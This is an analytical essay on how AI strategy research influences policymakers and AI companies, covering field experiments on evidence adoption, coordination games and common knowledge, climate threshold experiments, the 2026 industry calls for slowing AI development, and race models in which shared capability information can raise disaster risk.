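*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and revised their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the economists told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Because these mayors were chosen at random, the experiment is good evidence that the information caused the change.

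In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications with residents. The cities had helped to produce the evidence on their own residents, yet they adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed an existing message or created a new one. Cities kept changes to existing messages more often because they already had a routine for sending those messages.

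*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, by Vivalt and Coville, reports experiments in which policymakers, practitioners and researchers updated more on results that were better than they expected than on results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

The second habit can turn persuasion value negative. Suppose A's study is right only 65% of the time, but B treats a favourable result as if it came from the 75% study and funds the intervention when it shouldn't. That mistake is worth 40.5 units by A's credence and −4.5 by B's. A sponsor who is confident in the intervention has no financial reason to correct B, so stating a study's reliability clearly matters most when the reader is unlikely to ask about it.

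The finding about existing routines probably applies to AI too. A company that already tests its systems before release can add a test more easily than create a department, and a ministry can amend guidance more easily than write a law. The effects are less likely to be the same size. A mayor can send reminder letters cheaply, few people will object, and the extra revenue shows up within months. Slowing frontier AI development would cost companies a great deal, would need many people's consent, and might never produce proof that it was right. For an unsolicited strategy report to a government, ten percentage points is therefore closer to the maximum effect than to the average.

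### AI research that reached people in power

Prominent AI reports have certainly found important readers. It is harder to show that any of those readers then decided differently.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI systems might come to automate AI research. US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read it. Such direct evidence that a senior official has read a piece of research is unusual. But in the same interview, he said he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause as well. His answer is not evidence that the scenario changed a decision, and the reason he gave is a coordination problem that evidence about the danger alone would not remove.

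METR's time-horizon measurements estimate the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI included METR's assessment in the safety document it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, so the work had a place in a company's release process. Crediting METR with changing the release decision would require evidence that a worse result would have delayed or altered the release, and a published assessment of a released system can't provide that. Cases in which a company held something back could, but companies have reasons not to publicise them.

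The *International AI Safety Report* has the closest connection to governments, which commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. It summarises the evidence and deliberately recommends no policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree to accept the same document, but it also means that nobody can measure the report's influence by checking whether governments followed its recommendations. Any effect it has may come from giving officials a shared account of the facts, in which case much of its value would be coordination value.

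Even a decision that follows a report closely may have other causes. When the institute asked each participant in the 2023 project to explain their updates, three forecasters credited events outside the project. Governments seldom publish a comparable list of reasons. The people best placed to supply one are often the report's authors or the officials who championed it, and both may overstate the report's role.

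### The chance that a report changes a decision

Funder A needs to estimate the chance that B will act on a favourable report. Rethink Priorities used 30% in its example of a report for a global health funder. Given the 27% from the US cities, this seems reasonable, perhaps a little high, for an organisation that wants the evidence, helped to produce it and can act on it cheaply. A range of 10% to 30% seems fair for research that a funder or agency has requested.

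An estimate of the chance that an unrequested report on AI strategy leads to action should start from the Brazilian figure of 10%. It should then be lowered because the evidence on AI strategy is weaker and more contested than the evidence on tax letters, and because several people usually have to agree before anything happens. If each of these factors cuts the chance by two-thirds, 10% becomes about 1%. The chance is therefore 1% to 10% for a named decision-maker whom the researchers have briefed, and close to zero for an official who never sees the report.

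The basis for this range is weak. Neither end comes from an experiment on AI policy, and the two reductions are guesses. The Brazilian and American studies also concern small administrative changes, so they may be weak evidence about a rare decision by the head of an AI company.

Probability theory sets a firmer limit on how often research can be expected to persuade. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of updating to above 1%. In general, if a reader's credence is p and she will act only at t, then by her own credence an honest study has at most a p/t chance of raising it to t. This limit is 0.3/0.5 = 60% for Funder B. For an official who gives a danger a 2% chance of occurring and would act only at 20%, it is 10%, before allowing for inertia or political opposition. A sponsor who thinks the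 danger is real can expect better odds, but the reader won't share that expectation.

Whether A should pay depends on where the figure falls between 1% and 10%. By A's credence, the 75% study is worth about 0.5 units at 1% and 5 units at 10%. A gives up 0.69 units if the study costs $115,000, so at 1% the study isn't worth its cost even to a confident sponsor, while at 10% it returns about seven times what A gives up.

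Researchers could narrow the range by copying the Brazilian design. A group that plans to brief state legislators about an AI report could randomly choose which ones to brief this year and which to brief next year, then compare what the two groups do in the meantime. If 10% would act anyway and a briefing raised that to 20%, about 200 legislators in each group would usually be enough to detect the effect. Detecting an increase of one percentage point would take thousands. Too few people run the largest AI companies for such an experiment, so a sponsor will have to compare the plans they stated before the report came out with what they did afterwards.

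## Shared beliefs and joint action among companies, funders and governments

Coordination value is the gain from changing what actors expect of one another. It was zero for Funders A and B, but it can be a study's entire value for AI companies that would slow down only if their rivals did too.

### Two companies and one danger

Suppose two AI companies must each choose to slow down or continue. Both assign a probability of 0.1 to a danger that they can reduce only by slowing down together. The payoffs below are gains or losses compared with both continuing.

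| | If the danger is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A company slows and so does its rival | +4 | −1 |
| A company slows alone | −3 | −3 |
| A company continues | 0 | 0 |

Without a study, slowing together has an expected value of 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5 for each company, so both continue.

Suppose a perfect study shows that the danger is real, but only one company sees it. The other company still has a credence of 0.1 and continues. The informed company would lose 3 by slowing alone, so it continues too, and the study is worth nothing. If the study is public and both companies slow down whenever it confirms the danger, it is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to each. This is all coordination value, because a company that learned the truth but expected its rival to continue wouldn't slow down.

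A company that knows the danger is real, and thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, expects 4q − 3(1 − q) from slowing down. It breaks even when q is 3/7, about 43%, and slows down only if q is at least that high. If each company expects the other to continue, each does best by continuing, even though both know that slowing together would be better. Both continuing is therefore still an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing only its own choice. The study makes joint action possible but does not ensure it, so it is worth at most 0.4 to each company.

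To estimate the actual value, a sponsor needs the probability j that both companies slow down after the study confirms the danger, and the probability l that a given company then slows down alone. The study is worth 0.1 × (4j − 3l) to each company. If each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, this comes to 0.30. At 50% it is only 0.025. At 30% it is −0.027, which is worse than having no study, because a company that slows down will usually be alone.

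When the evidence of danger is weaker, each company also needs more confidence that its rival will slow down. If a company's credence in the danger after reading the study is p, slowing together is worth 5p − 1, and the company needs a probability of at least 3/(2 + 5p) that its rival will join in. If the study is right 75% of the time, a warning raises both companies' credence from 0.1 to 0.25. That is just above the 0.2 needed to make slowing together worthwhile, but each company would have to be 92% sure that the other will slow down. Better evidence can therefore help even companies that already agree they should slow down together, because it lowers the confidence each needs in its rival.

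Funders have the same problem when a project has a minimum size. Suppose the intervention that A and B disagree about needs the full $10M they have between them to achieve anything. If both pay after a favourable result from the 75% study, the study is worth 55 units by A's credence and 5 by B's. But each will pay only if it expects that the other will too.

### Why it matters how the companies find out

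Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses a well-known story to show how hard this is to achieve. Two generals can win only by attacking together. One learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends the other a messenger, who may not get through. The first general can't be sure the message arrived, so he waits for a reply. The second can't be sure the reply arrived, so he waits for an answer to it. No number of messages gives them common knowledge, and if they insist on certainty they never attack.

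Companies can coordinate without certainty. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied a weaker condition that replaces "knows" with "believes with a probability of at least p". For the two companies, p is 3/7, so each must think there is at least a 3/7 chance that both have seen the study, at least a 3/7 chance that the other is this confident, and so on. If the condition holds, there is an equilibrium in which both slow down.

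Even this condition can fail after many successful messages. Morris and Shin consider two generals who confirm every message and each look after their own division. A general who gets no reply thinks it slightly more likely that his own message was lost than that the reply was, because the reply could be lost only if his message had arrived. If he needs better than even odds that the other will attack, he does not attack. The other general foresees this and waits for a further confirmation. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so neither attacks. If they agree on a single message and no replies, they can attack together almost every time, because silence no longer suggests that the message was lost. Morris also showed that two people can be very likely to believe that the other believes, through any number of layers, without meeting Monderer and Samet's condition.

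The two companies would narrowly avoid this trap. If one message in ten goes missing, a company that gets no reply should still see a 47% chance that its rival received the message, which is above the 3/7 (about 43%) it needs to justify slowing down. If the loss from slowing alone were 5 instead of 3, the company would need 56%, and the habit of confirming every message would prevent the slowdown.

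The same findings can therefore be worth different amounts depending on how people receive them. Suppose researchers brief the companies privately, and each company thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has also been briefed. A briefed company will continue, so the briefings are worth nothing even if both companies get one. If the researchers have a 60% chance of reaching each company, a briefed company will slow down, but its rival often won't, and the briefings are worth about 0.07 to each company. A public report is worth 0.4 if both companies read it and each trusts the other to act on it.

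Publishing a report isn't enough to make its contents common knowledge, because a company can't assume that its rival has read it. A report that the heads of both companies have discussed in the same room comes much closer. Private briefings still make sense for an official whose decision doesn't depend on anyone else's, and who may ask franker questions in private.

A survey of opinion contains no new evidence about the danger, so a calculation like Funder A's would give it no value. But suppose both companies are already convinced of the danger, and each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other will slow down. A survey that corrects this underestimate could move each of them from 0 to +4. The best question would be "Would you slow down if the others did?", because people can agree about a danger without being willing to act on it. But if the answers show that one company would continue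 regardless, the other has good reason to continue as well.

Approximate common knowledge works best when people have few options. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the generals want to meet along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but one of them has only a forecast. Each shifts his position a little to allow for the forecast being wrong, then shifts again to allow for the other's shift. The only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather, even if the forecast is almost perfect. AI companies could have a similar difficulty if they had to choose a degree of slowdown from a continuous range. They should find it easier to act together on a report that recommends one definite step, such as a 90-day pause after a failed test, than on advice to slow down "in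 proportion to the risk".

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether groups can act together to avoid a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but the pledges were not binding.

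In the basic version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200 chips, or both were random.

| What the players didn't know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips per group | Players who bought fewer chips than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
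| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the loss did not reduce it. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than the others, but contributed about half as much.

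A known threshold makes each player's contribution decisive. If the threshold is 150 chips and nine players buy 15 each, the tenth can save herself €15 by buying another 15 for €6. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That is worth at most €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip returns to each player, but the chip costs €1 once the cheap ones have run out. The same chip is worth up to €2 to the group as a whole. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though everyone would gain if all bought them.

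How much must research narrow the uncertainty? In the model used by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, players can sustain cooperation if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

X / (c − b)

where X is the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the benefit of each chip to each player. With the same payoffs as before, this is 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips. They tested the prediction with five ranges, using 100 students for each.

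| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games, so they don't count as a replication. Reducing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but reducing it from 20 to 10 saved four. Research on a threshold can be worth nothing for joint action until it narrows the range past a dividing line, much as the 75% study was worth nothing for Funder A's own grant.

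In these games, players knew the range from the start. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which information arrived later, with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these groups got a warning with a narrower range after five rounds.

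Hurlstone and colleagues found that 90% of the groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120, compared with 30% of those that never got a warning. The share was 40% among groups warned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and 70% among groups warned that it was between $108 and $132. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance (p = 0.18), although the groups warned of the narrower range clearly contributed more. Only 20% of them contributed the $132 that would have made them safe.

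### Which AI questions would help companies act together?

In AI, the nearest equivalent of the threshold is the point beyond which companies could no longer control their systems. Companies might agree that this point exists and still race towards it, because each thinks one more month of its own work is unlikely to take AI past it. Research that located the point precisely, for example by finding a test that AI systems fail shortly before they become hard to control, could make a joint limit much easier to keep. Narrowing the estimate of when AI will reach that point from a ten-year range to a five-year range might make no difference.

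Evidence that a disaster would be much worse than companies now believe could help them cooperate. In the model, doubling X would double the range that players can tolerate, to 31.6 chips. Uncertainty about the loss didn't reduce cooperation in the games, but the players knew that the average loss was €15, and only the spread around it varied.

The players also knew the danger was real, whereas people dispute whether AI poses any danger at all. If the players had given the catastrophe only a 10% chance of being real, their expected loss would have been €1.50 and the tolerable range about 1.6 chips. Where many people doubt the danger, as Funder B would, research on whether it exists should probably come before research on where the threshold lies. The players were also students with identical payoffs and small sums at stake, so the exact success rates should not carry over to companies or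 governments.

If research can't narrow the uncertainty about a threshold enough, people can create an artificial one. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty that restricts trade with countries that don't take part. A country that stays out knows it will lose trade, even if nobody knows how much damage the atmosphere can take. For AI, this suggests research on limits that outsiders can measure, ways to check compliance, and penalties that companies would find credible.

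Research can also reduce the loss from slowing down alone. If that loss were 1 instead of 3 in the two-company example, a company that knew the danger was real would need only a 20% chance that its rival would follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the risk of slowing down alone for governments. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American advances closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. If that is correct, the United States needs less assurance from China before it acts, which is directly relevant to Vance's doubt about whether the United States could safely pause.

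### When one mistaken company is enough

A joint slowdown needs every company to take part, but any one of them can release a dangerous system by itself. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because it takes only one person who is too optimistic. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with its counterpart at auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less.

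Suppose releasing a certain AI system would be harmful, and each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one company releases the system is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If the companies pool their judgements and follow the majority, the system is released only if at least three of them are wrong, and the probability falls to 0.9%.

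If all five instead followed a single report with the same 10% error rate, the probability would be 10%. A shared report is much better than five private guesses, but five separate assessments that the companies compare are much better still, so funders have a reason to pay for several independent studies of the same question. The benefit shrinks if the studies rely on the same data or benchmark, because they will then tend to be wrong together.

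Pooling judgements also helps with the opposite error, failing to act on a real danger. If a slowdown requires all five companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising a real danger, all five will recognise it only 59% of the time. If they have agreed to follow the majority, they will slow down 99% of the time. The hard part is getting a company that disagrees with the majority to keep to the agreement.

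Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against it and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support the principle. This is a serious objection, since someone who publishes a warning against the wishes of colleagues is also acting alone, and is sometimes right. The principle seems safest for actions that nobody can undo and whose harms would fall mostly on others. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model, which anyone could then copy, fits this description better than publishing an argument.

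### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026, leaders and employees of the main AI companies publicly supported slowing down. Their statements are a rough test of how much shared belief can affect what companies do, though nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the statements.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatures at one count. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter presented no new evidence of danger. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

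The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so each of these companies could see that senior people at its rivals shared its concerns. But the two-company example requires more than shared concerns. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future coordination and didn't call for a slower pace now. Nobody promised to slow down if the others did, so a company had little reason to raise its estimate of q. An article on the news site Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the companies as agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though none could risk slowing down alone.

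The US government had already slowed individual companies without such an agreement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. Any later government action is therefore weak evidence that the letter had an effect.

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to the first of the essay's three steps, accepting independent evaluators inside the company, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Altman's pledge added more than general agreement would have, because it was a specific promise in response to a rival's.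 Evaluators inside both companies could also help each learn whether the other was keeping later promises. But both promises were about inspection, and neither committed a company to slow down.

Another contribution that month was a paper whose authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. When senior people from two rival companies sign the same text, each company learns something about the other's views that it couldn't learn from an outside report with the same content. But as with the July letter, agreement among researchers doesn't commit their employers.

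The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. Two months later, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb the fixed costs and small ones couldn't. Evidence about what the rules would cost small developers might answer this objection, but more common knowledge about the danger would not.

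In November, Pachocki proposed an artificial threshold of the kind the climate experiments support. He suggested measuring AI systems by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would agree not to pass a set score until they could monitor their systems well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report, notes that he didn't name a first threshold and that no binding agreement exists. Pachocki also concedes that new reasoning techniques can make a system more capable without changing its score, so companies could respect the limit and still reach a dangerous level of capability.

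Amodei announced in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that the company was moving engineers to safety and security work. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass human intelligence.

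A delay costs money, so rivals can learn more about Anthropic's intentions from it than from an essay. It is weaker evidence that shared belief produces joint action. Amodei said the company needed better safeguards, which would be a reason to wait even if nobody else did, and a six-week delay may be a much smaller loss than the loss of 3 in the example. Rivals may also discount what Anthropic says. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the company encourages others to race by competing to build the most advanced AI while trying to set an example of safety.

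By December, the leaders of the main AI companies had publicly told one another that they wanted a slower pace, so ignorance of each other's views could no longer be the main reason they hadn't agreed on one. They may have failed to agree because they lacked a precise limit and a way to check that others were respecting it. Their behaviour would then resemble that of the players who didn't know the threshold, who pledged generously but contributed little. Eleven weeks is also a short time to negotiate a limit or pass a law.

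The companies' payoffs may be less favorable to cooperation than those in the example, where a company that continues gets 0 whatever its rival does. Suppose a company would gain 5 by taking the lead while its rival slowed down. Since 5 is more than the 4 from slowing together, the company would continue even if it were certain that the rival would slow down, so common knowledge would not help. Amodei's conclusion fits this case: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." If he is right, another public statement of concern has almost no coordination value among the companies. It could still have persuasion value if it persuaded legislators, and research on enforceable rules would be worth more than either company's assurances.

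## When shared information makes outcomes worse

Information that is free, accurate and correctly understood can leave everyone worse off when people react to what others learn. Free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, because nobody else acts differently when she learns something.

### News that arrives before people share a risk

Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will yield 100 sacks of grain and the other nothing, but not which one. Both dislike risk and value a harvest by the square root of its size, so an even chance of 100 sacks or none is worth the same to them as 25 sacks for certain. If they agree now to split the crop, each will have 50 sacks. If a forecaster first announces whose field will fail, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Judged before anyone knows whose field will fail, the announcement makes each farmer worse off by the equivalent of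 25 sacks.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer concluded that a community of such people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. He added that early news may still be worth having if people can use it to produce more. In the example, both farmers would prefer the early announcement to none if the unlucky one could save more than about 17 sacks by replanting. They would do even better by signing the agreement first and then hearing the news.

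Later economists found the same conflict in whole markets. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) shows that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy's demand matches that of a single person who owns all its wealth. *The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) weighs the benefit of public information, which helps people protect themselves against a shock, against the harm it does by stopping them from trading the risk.

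### Learning who gains from a treaty

Countries can share a risk by signing a treaty before they know which of them will benefit. Suppose a treaty on AI would make one of two countries better off by 6 and the other worse off by 2. While neither knows which country will lose, each expects to gain 2 on average, so both sign. If a study identifies the loser before they sign, that country refuses and both get 0. In the four-part split, this loss is negative persuasion value, because the losing country would refuse even if it still expected the other to sign.

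Climate economists have studied this problem for decades. *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) found that countries do better if they negotiate before they learn how much damage each will suffer. *Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) found that the prospect of learning generally lowers the welfare countries can achieve through a treaty. *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013) qualified this conclusion. In its model, learning does harm mainly when it reveals how the benefits are distributed, and payments between countries can offset the harm. In the two-country example, a payment of 4 from the winner to the loser would leave each with a gain of 2.

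Signing early helps only if the eventual loser can't easily walk out. If it can, ignorance merely postpones the collapse.

Research that compares countries' positions in AI could make outcomes worse. ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead may reassure the United States, but China also learns from it that an agreement to freeze development would keep China in second place. Evidence about a danger that threatens both countries equally doesn't create this problem.

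### How a better-informed player can lose

Information can also hurt whoever receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two competing manufacturers. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the second firm will see the first firm's output before choosing its own. Knowing this, the first firm produces 6, and the second does best by producing 3. The first firm's profit rises to 18, while the second's falls from 16 to 9.

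The second firm loses 7 by being better informed, but only because the first firm knows the second will look. If the second firm could look in secret, the first would still produce 4 and the second would lose nothing. Readers of a published report are in the second firm's position, because each can adjust to what the others have probably read.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove a much more general result. They treat a player's information as a noisy channel and ask how the player's expected payoff responds to a very small change in that channel. In almost every game, some such change reduces a player's information and raises that player's expected payoff. The result assumes that the channel can change in any way, and it applies to one equilibrium at a time because a game can have several. They also give a further condition under which every player gains when all of them have less information.

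The theorem doesn't show that publishing a given study will do harm, because it measures information with a single number, and on such a scale even a lone decision-maker can prefer less information. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the 75% study scores 0.037 for Funder A but is worth nothing, while a study that detects harm one time in five, with no false alarms, scores 0.029 and is worth 0.4 units. In simulations of the two manufacturers, Bertschinger and colleagues found that slightly better information could help or hurt either firm, depending on how noisy the information already was.

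### Racing to build the first powerful AI

The best-known warning about shared information in AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

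A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows any team's capability, even its own. If both start at full safety and one cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/2. The cut also adds a disaster risk of x in the half of cases where that team would have won anyway, which is a loss of x/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team cuts safety and there is no disaster.

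If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. Weak teams then take large risks, and a disaster is likely mainly when both teams are weak. The average risk is 1/3.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead in capability, because the other team could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions. A lead of 1 or more allows full safety, but a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. The average risk rises to 5/12.

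The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give quite different results for other values:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% | 67% |

Public information is riskier than private information in the first column and safer in the second. With five teams, what they know about one another hardly affects the risk, because most of the danger comes from the number of competitors. The 0% in the top row has little practical use because AI companies can't forget what their own systems can do.

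### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of this set-up, with two states as the competitors. But they drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. A state with score k₁ beats a rival with score k₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

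Publishing the rivals' capabilities now has two opposed effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because competing harder is unlikely to change who wins. States that learn they are close cut safety to gain an edge. When two rivals are equal, one that cuts safety raises its probability of winning by about m/4 for each unit it gives up, where m is decisiveness, so the temptation to cut safety weakens quickly as m falls. In simulations with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6, and riskier above that.

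Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so it rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have prevented that race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, however, encouraged a race by showing Americans that they had a close rival. President Eisenhower had given a satellite programme low priority, but after the launch he made it urgent. These examples make the model easier to believe but don't test it, because nobody measured how much safety either side gave up.

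The model leaves out the states' ability to reach agreements, spy on each other or choose what to disclose. Their budgets are fixed, neither can stay out of the race, and decisiveness doesn't change as the technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, and that everyone knows how well safety work prevents disasters. In a summary of the paper, they warn readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

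Both papers are about information on capabilities, which is their most important limit for AI strategy research. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose more safety, or at least no less, when the average harm from a disaster is higher, whatever they know about each other. Evidence that a disaster would be worse than companies think should therefore make the race safer, even where a ranking of the companies by capability would make it more dangerous.

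States and companies act on their beliefs about decisiveness, which may be wrong. A company that expects automated AI research to turn a small lead into a permanent one will behave as if m were high. A strategy report that exaggerates the advantage of being first could therefore increase the danger even if it reveals nothing about a rival. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *AI race* warns of a similar side effect from the race models themselves, since teams who hear that ignorance is safer may become more secretive and trust each other less.

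### Giving a public report too much weight

Shared information can do harm even when nobody is racing. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a large group of people who each choose a number. Everyone wants to be close to the truth and also close to what the others choose, with a weight of r on matching the others. Each person has a private estimate of the truth, and all of them see the same public estimate. If β is the precision of a private estimate (one divided by the variance of its error) and α is the precision of the public one, each person gives the public estimate a weight of

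α / (α + (1 − r)β)

When people have no wish to match others, the weight they put on the public estimate is α / (α + β), which is the most accurate way to combine the two estimates. The weight rises with r, the strength of the wish to match others, because the public estimate is also the best guide to what other people will choose.

Suppose r is 3/4 and the public estimate is one-eighth as precise as a private one. Accuracy alone would justify giving the public estimate a weight of 1/9, but people rationally give it 1/3. If their average squared error without the public estimate is 1, a weight of 1/9 would lower it to 0.89. The weight of 1/3 raises it to 1.33, so publishing the estimate leaves the group further from the truth.

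Svensson (2006), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports openness, although many people read it as a case for central banks to say less. A small improvement in the public estimate does harm only if r is above 1/2 and α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. A central bank's forecast would therefore have to be less than an eighth as precise as one trader's, which Svensson thought extremely unlikely. He also showed that a public estimate as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

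The test for whether to publish at all is stricter than the one-eighth rule. Publishing beats silence only if α/β is above 2r − 1, which is 1/2 when r is 3/4. Svensson sets this comparison aside because central banks always operate with some public information already available. That may not be true of a new question in AI strategy. Still, few funders or officials know twice as much about such a question as someone who has spent months on it. Harm is more plausible when outsiders publish estimates of what a company's systems can do for readers who work at that company.

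Morris and Shin also assume that matching other people is worth nothing to the group, since one person's gain is another's loss. That assumption fits funders who mainly want to avoid being wrong alone, but not the two AI companies in the earlier example, which gain a great deal by slowing down together.

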